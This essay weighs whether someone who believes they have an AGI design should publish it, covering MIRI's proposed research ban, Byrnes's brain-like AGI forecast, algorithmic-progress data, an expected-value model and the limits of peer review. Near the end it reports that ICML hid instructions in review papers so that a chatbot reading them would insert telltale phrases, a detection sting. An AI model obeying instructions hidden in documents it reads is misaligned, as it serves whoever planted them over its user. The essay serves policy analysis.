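Yudkowsky and Soares want the law to go much further. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that it should be illegal to publish research into more powerful and efficient AI techniques. MIRI's governance researchers propose a similar ban in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a group of countries that limited the computing power used for training, monitored the necessary chips, and banned research that could advance AI towards superintelligence or make the limits harder to enforce.

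Anyone who accepts the case for the draft's limit on computing power has a strong reason to restrict research on algorithms too, as the draft does. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, but a better algorithm achieves more with each calculation. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, then after five years a run at the limit could produce what had once needed 32 times as much computing power. A published design for an AGI that runs on an ordinary computer would make the limit useless.

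In the United States, free speech is the most obvious obstacle to banning the publication of a category of scientific ideas. Such a ban would restrict speech because of its content, which courts rarely allow. A treaty would not solve the problem, because the Supreme Court has held that treaties cannot override constitutional rights. The government might have more success restricting code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it also recognised that the government may have reasons to regulate what code does. A ban on posting a working AGI program would therefore be more likely to survive in court than a ban on explaining the algorithm, though a skilled reader could use the explanation to write the program.

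Supporters could reply that the Atomic Energy Act already restricts a category of scientific ideas, and that a sufficiently dangerous technology deserves similar treatment. But officials know fairly well which information concerns nuclear weapon design, while dangerous AI research is much harder to separate from the rest. A more efficient training method might help a hospital read scans as well as a laboratory build AGI, and safety researchers often need to study the same systems they want to control.

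A ban would also be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and look for large data centres, but someone can invent an algorithm with a notebook and test it on a small computer. The ban would probably still affect companies, universities and conferences, which have money and reputations to lose. That could slow the field considerably, since most advances build on other people's published work. The ban would have much less effect on an anonymous author with a finished design, who needs to upload it only once and could do so from a country that had not signed the treaty.

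## How much danger a written design carries

The danger of a published design depends on what it adds to what its readers already have. A ban on publishing algorithms would do the most good if the main obstacle to building AGI were a missing algorithm. If the main obstacle is instead the lack of a data centre, most people can do little with a correct design, and an author who withholds one prevents little harm.

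### What else a builder needs

A reader with a working design still has to build the system, which usually takes computing power, training data, skilled engineers and money. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay about how AGI might arrive suddenly, estimated that 3 × 10²³ calculations cost roughly $200,000 and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At the higher price, a training run as large as GPT-4's would cost about $13 million, and one at the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws would cost about $67 million. Large companies and governments can afford that, but hardly any hobbyists can.

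Anyone can download cleaned-up collections of web pages for free, but laboratories also buy a lot of specialist data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data in the billions of dollars. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, concludes that data shortages would probably only slow AI's rapid self-improvement, not stop it.

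Engineers also have to keep thousands of chips working together, and a paper about a learning method may not explain how. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes imagines a company that buys more chips and can then use only 40% of their capacity, down from 60%, until its engineers fix the connections between them.

Few readers outside the leading laboratories, some start-ups and a few governments have all these things, so most could act on a correct design only if it did not need the expensive inputs.

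### Byrnes's scarce idea

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects that kind of design. He doubts that large language models will become AGI, and thinks somebody will eventually discover a different learning method, similar to the one in the human brain. The brain proves that such a method exists. Its outer layer, the cortex, has about 100 million similar repeating units, and Byrnes believes they run more or less the same learning algorithm. The human genome is small, so he infers that the algorithm must be fairly simple, even though people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets.

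He guesses that someone could train a human-level AGI from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute would cost about $13,000 at the price above. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips, which are cheap enough to be almost impossible to track, and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

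He also expects very little development work between the first impressive version and a superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how language models might lead to superintelligence, assumes millions. Byrnes argues that language models are useful early because they learn by imitating human writing, but that this gives them no clear way past human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. It would look unimpressive until its developers had solved nearly every problem, and then pass human level with little extra effort. He thinks this last stretch would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run.

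If Byrnes is right, a correct design would be extremely dangerous to post. He thinks that once people knew the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it, and governments watching large data centres would miss most of them. He says AGI will come through the work of researchers who test toy models and publish on arXiv and GitHub. To slow the final stage deliberately, one group would have to be far ahead and keep its algorithms extremely secret, and even then he would expect to gain months rather than years.

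Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear suddenly, years after they became possible. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made a more damaging objection in the comments. He expects weak and inefficient versions of any new method to come first, and he expects somebody with a large computing cluster to use the method to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He adds that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but getting from that core to current systems still took many years of work.

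Byrnes replies that the weak versions would do only what language models can already do, so few people would notice them. Another commenter suggests that the brain might depend on something like 20 separate innovations, since evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful. In that case, a document revealing one of those innovations would be worth much less than Byrnes's argument implies.

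The brain shows that an efficient learning method is possible, but not that a few pages could convey it or that a gaming card could run it. Byrnes declines to defend the gaming-card figure in the essay. One critic of *Foom & Doom 1* complained that its most controversial claims rest on intuition alone, which seems fair. But an author who thinks he has found such a method has little reason to be reassured by the argument's weakness, because his own design would be the missing evidence.

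### Scale and small improvements

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. On this view, progress comes from larger training runs and many small improvements, so one document matters little. Someone who has read every published paper but owns no data centre is still far behind.

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm. It makes regulation easier because only a few companies can build the most capable systems and their data centres are hard to hide. He contrasts it with "Proliferation", in which small, cheap models spread widely and regulators struggle to find the people training them. Byrnes's scenario is an extreme case of proliferation.

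Several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it. One of Byrnes's critics infers from this that most gains come from scale. Another commenter points out that the designs may all share a limitation that a different approach would avoid. Researchers can better test whether most gains come from scale by rebuilding old language-model methods and measuring how much computing power the new ones save.

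### What better methods were worth

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms had made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small models with and without various innovations and comparing how much computing power each version needed to reach the same score. Most of the innovations cut the computing power needed by less than half. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient at small scale, compared with the 21.7 times they would have given if their separate gains had multiplied.

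Most of the remaining progress seems to come from two changes that became more valuable as training runs grew. The larger was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate made training about 77 times more efficient at the scale of 2017 training runs and 352 times at the scale of 2023 runs. The other was a 2022 correction to how developers divided computing power between making a model bigger and training it on more text, which improved efficiency by another factor of 3.7 by 2023. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the two changes together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct.

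This evidence partly supports both sides. The transformer paper gave its readers a bigger advantage than all the small improvements combined, so a single document can matter a great deal. But it helped people with large computers most. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that for a run as small as 10¹⁶ calculations, a decade of progress may have been worth only a factor of 20.

A single data-centre chip, however, would finish such a run in about 25 seconds. In a month the same chip could do about 10²¹ operations, which is between the scales the team uses for 2017 and 2023. A hobbyist who rents one chip can therefore get much of the transformer's advantage, though the leading laboratories get more.

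These figures are uncertain because the team extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters to runs more than 10,000 times larger. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, called this kind of extrapolation heroic. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap.

An algorithm may not be the most valuable thing to know. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in published model designs with improvements in open data sets and found that better data had contributed more. They say a naive reading of their result is that most progress from 2019 to 2024 was just better data engineering.

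Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. A program called nanochat can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes guesses that this roughly 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips. A paper that explained only the learning methods would have supplied the factor of 5, but its readers could now download much of the rest for free.

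A new method can still change the pace of the field. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem at length before answering, often through training that rewards correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed the speedup to these models.

### How soon others catch up

A design that needs a data centre today may not need one for long. The computing power needed for a given level of ability falls each year, and estimates of the yearly drop range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

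*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at MIRI, estimates that the cost of matching an earlier model's capabilities will fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $5 million a year later, with the interval running from $500,000 to $50 million. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the headline figure of 60 depends on a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which were easy to match with less computing power. The objection is reasonable, but even a factor of 2 each year would let many more people afford to build a published design after a decade.

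Withholding a design prevents this only until somebody else thinks of it. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later. DeepSeek may have started before o1 appeared, but OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, and knowing that makes a method much easier to find.

Published ideas can also take time to matter. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, OpenAI used it in the first GPT a year later, and GPT-4 followed in 2023. The 2022 correction to training methods came two years after the advice it replaced. Byrnes suggests that the mistake in the earlier advice made little difference until training runs became huge, and that researchers then found it quite quickly.

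Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the same reasoning to a world where nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, so somebody would soon notice. Forethought concludes that people can't suppress such ideas for long while computing power keeps growing. It also thinks that limits on computing power alone would slow this kind of progress, which weakens the case for the ban on algorithm research in MIRI's draft treaty. Even if both conclusions are right, they offer no protection from a method that runs on a gaming card.

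These cases suggest a lead time of months to perhaps a couple of years for an idea that well-funded teams are already looking for. But they are a biased sample, because nobody can measure how long undiscovered ideas will take to find. Neuroscientists have been looking for the cortex's algorithm for decades, so publishing it could bring AGI forward by many years.

Publishing a design gives nobody lead time unless a capable reader recognises the idea. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that works best at large scale may bring only modest gains in a small test, or even make the results worse. A correct design could therefore go unnoticed on a forum for years, although readers who use AI agents to read many old papers may make that less likely.

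### Putting numbers on the decision

A simple calculation can show how these uncertainties combine. Let *p* be the chance that the design works. Let *T* be the lead time in years that publishing gives other people, and *h* the harm that each of those years does. Let *b* be the benefit of publishing if the design works, mainly warning people and helping safety researchers prepare. If it fails, the author gets feedback worth *f*, while readers bear a cost *n* from the extra noise. Publishing is worth it when:

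*p*(*b* − *hT*) + (1 − *p*)(*f* − *n*) > 0

The table applies this to two invented cases, a hobbyist and a professional team. All the terms are in dollars so that they can be added. The hobbyist has a long lead time because nobody else is pursuing the idea, while the team has rivals close behind.

| Input | Hobbyist's sketch | Professional team's tested method |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance that it works | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
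| *T*, lead time | 2 years | 6 months |
| *h*, harm per year of lead time | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| *b*, benefit if it works | $500 million | $200 million |
| *f*, feedback if it fails | $5,000 | $1.1 million |
| *n*, noise if it fails | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected value of publishing | About +$2,500 | About −$29 million |

On these figures, the hobbyist should publish. If the design works, publishing does $1.5 billion more harm than good, but the chance of that is one in a million, so the expected loss is $1,500. That is less than the $4,000 by which the value of the feedback exceeds the cost of the noise. The team should not publish, because its expected loss of $30 million is far larger than anything it could gain from feedback.

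The team's decision depends almost entirely on whether *b* is larger than *hT*. Publishing would be the better choice if its rivals were less than about 11 weeks from the same discovery. The hobbyist's decision depends on *p* and *h*, and it reverses once *h* exceeds $2.25 billion a year, which is equivalent to only 225 deaths a year if a life is valued at $10 million.

The hobbyist's result also assumes that he would otherwise tell nobody. Suppose he could get $4,500 worth of the same feedback by showing the sketch privately to one competent reader. Publishing would then add only $500 of feedback and still cost other people $1,000 in noise, so it would be a mistake even if the design could not work. A harmless design can still be worth publishing despite the asymmetry argument for withholding, but only if public readers would notice something that private ones would miss.

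Authors can estimate *f* and *n* roughly by counting the hours that criticism saves and the hours that bad posts waste. Past discoveries give some idea of *T*. Experienced readers may be able to narrow down *p*, though not precisely. Nobody can measure *h* or *b* before an AGI exists, and people disagree even about what to count. Someone who mainly wants people alive today to benefit from AGI soon might think *h* is negative.

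The calculation also treats lead time as a single number. A design might speed up a leading laboratory by six months and a criminal group by ten years, and helping the group could do more harm even though far fewer people would expect it to succeed. A fuller calculation would add up the harm from each kind of reader. The total is large in Byrnes's scenario because so many readers could build the system, whereas only a few could in the Big Compute picture.

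### When the stakes outweigh the odds

Amateur AGI designs almost certainly won't work. That is a good reason to spend little time on them, but it does not prove that posting them is safe. If *h* in the hobbyist's case were $1 trillion a year instead of $1 billion, publishing would have an expected cost of about $2 million, even with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The expected cost would be higher still if the harm were a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity.

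The obvious objection is that this reasoning lets any crank claim importance. He can say that his design might end the world, and that the stakes are so high that even a tiny chance matters. If nobody can rule out his claim completely, he and thousands of others could use the same argument to demand secrecy, money and experts' time.

However, his insistence isn't evidence that the design works. The harm from AGI would be much the same whoever invented it, so describing that harm more vividly doesn't set his notebook apart from anyone else's. Adding more dramatic claims should usually lower *p*, because more things have to be true at once. For example, a program is less likely to become an AGI and take over the world within a day than just to become an AGI.

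The calculation also applies only to the author's decision about whether to post. It may give a crank a reason to keep quiet without giving anyone else a reason to read the notebook. An expert deciding whether to spend two hours on it has to consider how likely reading it is to change what happens, and a thousand other notebooks may deserve those hours just as much.

If *h* is made a thousand times larger because AGI could be catastrophic, *b* might be a thousand times larger too, since an early warning could help prevent the catastrophe. When both are enormous, the result depends on which is bigger, and a small change in the two guesses can reverse it. The author then can't use the formula to decide what to do, though it still favours a private check that takes little effort over an irreversible release.

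Before the first nuclear test, physicists faced a similar problem when they worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* recounts that, although the danger seemed improbable, they analysed it in detail until their estimate of its probability fell below a level they could accept, and then went ahead. They could do this because they understood the relevant physics fairly well. No comparable theory predicts whether an untested learning method will become an AGI, so an author has to rely much more on other people's judgement of the design.

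## What peer review can and cannot establish

Researchers usually get other people's judgement of their work through peer review. Reviewers are good at finding mistakes, and an AGI design that nobody else has read probably contains some. But reviewers can seldom confirm that an untested design would work, and conferences don't choose them for their ability to judge whether a design is safe to publish.

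### What a reviewer does

The organisers of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, say reviewers judge a paper on correctness and significance. A paper is correct if convincing evidence supports its main claims, and significant if its finding is new, unexpected and important. The organisers consider significance entirely subjective and correctness mostly objective, though correctness can take a huge amount of work to check.

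A reviewer reads the paper, compares it with earlier work, and writes a critique with a score and requests for changes. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the form that NeurIPS reviewers filled in for 2021. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 (trivial or wrong) to 10 (a seminal paper) and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. A confidence rating of 3 meant that the reviewer was "fairly confident" but had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details.

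Most reviewers don't run a paper's code or repeat its experiments. ICLR encourages authors to submit code but does not require reviewers to look at it or read the appendices. It limits the main text to nine pages, so someone with a blueprint as long as Van Derven's would have to choose what to put in those nine pages. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, assume that a proper review takes about two hours.

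A reviewer can learn a lot in the limited time available. Suppose an author claims her prototype learns video games with a tenth of the usual practice. A reviewer might recognise her algorithm from an old paper, or notice that she compared it with an outdated method. He might ask her to test it on less familiar games, and to remove one component at a time to see which produces the gain. But he would normally take the scores on trust. If she submitted only a written design, he could judge only whether the argument was coherent.

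### How often reviewers agree

NeurIPS has twice measured how much the decision on a paper depends on which committee reviews it. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees, neither of which saw the other's reviews. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the 2014 experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer and colleagues ran the 2021 experiment.

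| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Papers that only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement to expect from random verdicts | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Chance that the other committee would reject an accepted paper | About 49% | About 51% |
| Chance that the other committee would accept a rejected paper | 17.5% | 14.9% |

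The committees did better than chance, but a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Many of the disputed papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about them, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts, each unanimously.

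The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This gives reason to doubt that reviewers would recognise a working AGI design, which would presumably be among the most important papers ever submitted.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to explain the inconsistency by splitting each reviewer's score into three parts:

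score = *f* + *b* + *e*

Here *f* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is how generous the reviewer generally is, and *e* is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. They estimated the variances of these parts as 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so about half of the variation in scores after correcting for generosity came from personal opinion.

This may be too optimistic. If three reviewers' opinions were independent, averaging them would cancel out much of the disagreement, and the two committees' average scores should have correlated at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. To reproduce it, Arbuzov and colleagues had to assume that personal opinion varies 2.45 times as much as shared judgement, in which case only 29% of the variation in single reviews is shared. Reviewers also discuss papers and adjust their scores, so their scores may agree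 more than those of independent readers would.

Later studies also suggest that reviewers often disagree. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores to simulate pairs of committees for ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that they would disagree on 20% to 25% of the papers, with no robust trend over time. Huang, the sole author, calls the estimates exploratory. When he tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it estimated 21.9% disagreement, while the actual figure was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared reviews from 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

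Reviewers seem better at rejecting bad work than at picking out good work. Among papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant link between a paper's review score and its later citation count, though a link is harder to detect because accepted papers all have fairly high scores. Among rejected papers, those with lower scores did tend to attract fewer citations. More than a third of the rejected papers later appeared in other high-quality venues.

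An author can roughly estimate how much acceptance would raise the odds that an AGI design works. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a conference accepts 98% of papers in the top 0.5% and 5% of papers in the bottom half. If reviewers could separate working designs from failing ones equally well, which is a very generous assumption, acceptance would multiply the odds that a design works by about 20, raising a starting chance of one in 10,000 to about one in 500. The real effect would be smaller, because "quality" in the simulation means what reviewers agree on. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both preferred papers with long reference lists would make consistent decisions, but that would not make the decisions correct.

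The reviews are more useful to the author than the verdict. The author learns little from a reviewer who calls the idea uninteresting, since three other reviewers might have liked it, but a reviewer who identifies an impossible step in the algorithm may save years of work.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its referees

DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model, is the best recent argument for reviewing AI systems. DeepSeek released it with a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published a reviewed version of the paper in September. According to Macau Post Daily's *DeepSeek's R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM*, *Nature* described it as the first major language model to go through formal peer review.

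In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek toned down language that described the model as if it were a person. It also clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data it had used, and added information about the model's safety. In supplementary material, it disclosed that training R1 from an existing model had cost about $294,000, not counting the much larger cost of that existing model. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that unless companies routinely share such information, it is very hard to evaluate whether their systems pose risks.

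Nature's *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), an editorial from the same month, argued that peer review is good for AI models and invited companies to submit theirs. Review is useful because a company writing its own technical report can choose which tests to include and how to describe them, while a referee can ask about the ones it left out. It also helps policymakers who can't assess the work themselves to know that several experts have scrutinised it. ICLR's organisers give this as one of their reasons for reviewing papers.

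R1 was an unusually easy case, though. DeepSeek had already released the weights, so anyone who doubted the paper could run the model. The referees also could not affect access to the model, because users had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than 10.9 million times by September. The referees improved the public account of an existing system, whereas reviewers of an AGI design would have to predict how a system would behave before anyone had built it.

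### "Sparks of AGI"

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers posted a paper, usually called "Sparks of AGI", without peer review. They had tested GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks before its public release and described the model as an early and incomplete version of an AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote in an essay republished by Communications of the ACM that this claim "would never survive serious scientific peer review".

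Marcus made two objections to the claim that GPT-4 might be an early AGI. First, the claim was too vague to be wrong, because under a loose enough definition a calculator might be an early AGI too. Second, nobody outside OpenAI could test it, because the company had revealed neither GPT-4's architecture nor its training data. If a puzzle and its answer were in that data, solving the puzzle would show memory rather than reasoning. Marcus added that OpenAI had begun to include users' experiments in the training data, which would make it even harder to find a puzzle that wasn't already there. He thought that if a crank demanded scientific credit for a secret method and showed only its output, most scientists would stop reading.

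His point about the training data is the more serious one. A referee could have fixed the vagueness by insisting on a definition or a more modest title, but could not have ruled out memorisation without access to the data. DeepSeek did not release its training data either, so its referees could only get a better description of it.

Marcus is probably too confident that reviewers would have rejected the paper. Their verdicts vary so much that a sympathetic group might well have accepted it with some changes. Reviewers also have power only over authors who want to be published. DeepSeek made changes to get into *Nature*, but Microsoft's researchers already had wide attention and could have ignored any objections. Someone who posts an AGI design on a forum is similarly free to ignore them.

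### Speed and volume

Peer review is slow compared with the pace of AI research. NeurIPS took four months to reach its decisions in 2021, and ICLR plans to take 12 weeks for its 2027 conference. DeepSeek released a reasoning model only about four months after OpenAI released its first. A paper on a fast-moving subject can be out of date before its reviewers finish. The delay matters less to an author facing a potentially irreversible decision, since waiting 12 weeks does little harm if nobody else is close to the same idea.

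The number of papers is a more serious problem. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing the 2026 papers took 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work for one researcher. They expect ICLR to receive more than 60,000 submissions for 2027. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that each paper gets less attention when there are so many, and that conferences may reject borderline papers only for lack of room.

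Conferences have recruited more reviewers to cope with rising submissions. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), the number of reviewers listed at ICLR roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while submissions grew by about 60%. But each area chair, who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision, had more papers to handle, and the number of reviewers does not measure their expertise. The measurements, which stop in 2025, do not clearly show that verdicts have become less consistent.

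Some reviewers now leave the work to a language model. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reported that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were probably AI-generated. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) described running two AI detectors on more than 75,000 reviews, because there were too many for people to check. Authors also relied on language models. ICLR found many submissions that cited documents that don't exist, and rejected those papers after people had checked the references by hand.

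An AI-written review could still catch an error in an AGI design. But the author submitted the paper to get an expert's attention, and can't tell whether an expert has read it.

### Designs that fit no venue

An unusual design may never reach a reviewer. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced in October that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review before arXiv accepts them. In a passage quoted by HKUST Library, arXiv explained that language models had made papers fast and easy to write, especially ones with no new results. Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, said in a post quoted by MEXC that the moderators lacked the resources to tell good surveys from bad ones. arXiv may extend the rule to other subjects if they receive large numbers of similar papers.

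If moderators apply the rule to an AGI design with no experiments, reviewers will ask for them. The limits arXiv added in 2026 on papers per author and unchecked AI text matter less to someone with a single, carefully written design.

ICLR also has a new rule for 2027 that limits people who have never published at a major AI conference or journal to one submission, unless a co-author has. An outsider with one design can still submit it, but has a poor chance of acceptance. Last time, when no author was qualified to review, ICLR rejected a quarter of submissions before full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. The organisers say many of the papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors were low-quality or AI-generated, and many others were excellent.

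arXiv's rules do little to stop a design from spreading. Stanford authors whose papers arXiv won't take can get a permanent identifier from the Stanford Digital Repository, and Van Derven used Zenodo and several other sites. An author who posts elsewhere loses only some visibility and the slight credibility of having passed arXiv's moderation, and readers lose a check that might have taken a moderator about 30 seconds.

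### Reviewing a dangerous paper

Conference reviewers are not specifically trained to judge hazards. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers could flag a paper for ethics review over concerns such as bias, privacy, plagiarism or harmful applications, but no category on the form specifically covered losing control of an AI system. Two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced fewer than one match on average, so the flags had some basis, but the committees disagreed about most of the papers they flagged.

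The scoring can even work against caution. A reviewer who believes an AGI design would work should give it top marks for significance, even though its working is also what would make it dangerous. The usual reward for high marks is publication.

Submitting a design for review also spreads it. At a typical conference, three reviewers, an area chair and a senior area chair can read the paper. By Conjecture's formula, if each of those five people is 95% reliable, there is a 77% chance that they all keep the secret. Authors whose papers are rejected often try another conference, which adds another five readers and lowers the chance to 60%, and a third attempt lowers it to 46%. These readers may also be the worst people to tell, because experts who can judge an AGI design can probably build one, and many work for companies that want to build AGI.

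Under ICLR's rules, every submission becomes public after the decisions, along with the reviews and the authors' names, even if the paper is rejected. Authors can erase a paper by withdrawing it before the submission deadline, but a paper withdrawn later stays on a public list and cannot be deleted. Submitting a design to ICLR therefore means publishing it within about three months. At NeurIPS in 2021, by contrast, rejected papers and their reviews stayed private unless the authors chose to release the reviews.

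A venue's software can fail too. During the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that manages submissions, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many of the papers. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed, and ICLR called the leak an unprecedented attack on the conference's integrity. Although the leaker was after names, a system that can't protect reviewers' identities shouldn't be trusted to keep a dangerous algorithm secret.

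Reviewers can also leak a design without meaning to. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) warns that giving a manuscript to an AI tool can breach confidentiality, because the tool may learn from it. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in papers it sent out for review, so that a chatbot reading one would insert telltale phrases into its answer. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post, reports that this caught reviewers who had been assigned to a group barred from using AI, in about 800 reviews. ICML rejected about 500 papers by those reviewers. The post's author thinks the whole process has become too bureaucratic to save.

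ICML also lets reviewers use language models more freely if the authors consent. Someone with a dangerous design should refuse, because the chatbot might belong to one of the few companies that could afford to build the system. The sting suggests that a refusal may not be enough.

An author can reduce these risks by submitting only the test results and withholding the method, as on Navaie's disclosure ladder. Most conferences would probably reject such a paper because it omits what reviewers need to check. A private reading by one or two trusted experts is still safer, and they can spend more than two hours on the paper.

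### Independent checks in safety research

Navaie doubts that safety researchers hold themselves to a stricter standard. He argues that AI researchers too often accept one team's experiments and a polite review as sufficient evidence, and that those who try to break published results get few rewards. For safety claims, he wants at least one independent team to attempt a hostile replication.

In a 2026 pilot, he coded ten papers on alignment: four on training with human feedback, three on deliberately attacking models, two on the inner workings of neural networks and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine had a substantial discussion of their limitations.

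None of the ten papers in the pilot cited an independent check, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 27.8%. If the rate were 27.8%, a random sample of ten would contain no such papers only about 4% of the time. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that fewer than half of alignment papers cite independent checks. It can't show that almost none do, because even if one paper in ten did, a random sample of ten would contain none of them 35% of the time.

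Navaie, who argues for more verification, also coded the papers alone using his own criteria, so nobody knows whether a second person would have reached the same counts. Most replications happen after a paper appears, so the paper can't cite them, and some of the ten claims may have been checked since. Navaie calls the results indicative and plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder. If that study also found no replications, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

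Despite these doubts, the pilot suggests that published safety research often lacks the outside testing that people reasonably demand of an AGI design. An author rejected for lacking independent verification can fairly point this out, but doing so doesn't make the design more likely to work.

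## How safety researchers judge designs posted by their authors

An author who skips peer review usually posts the design on a forum or emails it to a researcher. The people who receive it don't have to read it, and some get several such designs a day. They look for quick ways to pick out the few worth an hour of reading.

### What to put in a cold email

Someone on LessWrong asked what to do after inventing AGI. One respondent advised against publishing and suggested asking well-known alignment researchers for ideas, preferably through a mutual acquaintance. An inventor with some standing as a researcher could ask one of them directly for a video call. The respondent thought humanity would probably be doomed if AGI had already arrived, and could suggest only measures unlikely to work, such as hastily building a reward system based on a model of human beings.

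Another reply suggested something even a stranger could do, which was to email one person at each of up to three leading safety organisations and explain precisely what makes the system look like a general intelligence. The email would include the system's scores on named evaluations at several scales, its computing budget, and how it behaved during training. One suggested score was pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts solves a programming problem. A system that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a pass@10 of about 40% and a pass@100 of over 99% if the attempts are independent, so a reported score of 99% means very little without *k*.

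An honest author can provide these details with almost no effort, because anyone who has trained a system already has the scores and logs. Someone who has only imagined one must make them up, and made-up figures tend to contradict one another. For example, an author might claim to have trained a system over a weekend on one gaming card, using 10²² calculations. A card doing 50 trillion useful calculations a second would need more than six years. The recipient can spot this problem in a minute without seeing the algorithm.

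Checking the figures first saves time. Spending five minutes on each of 10,000 designs would take about 830 hours. If that eliminated 99% of them, reading the remaining 100 properly would take another 200 hours, compared with 20,000 hours for reading them all. The limit of three recipients also makes a leak less likely.

But the advice only suits people who have built something. *Shall we bite the apple?* has no scores for the whole system. Someone with only a written design will probably get no answer, whether the design is good or bad.

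### Breakthroughs that only a chatbot has confirmed

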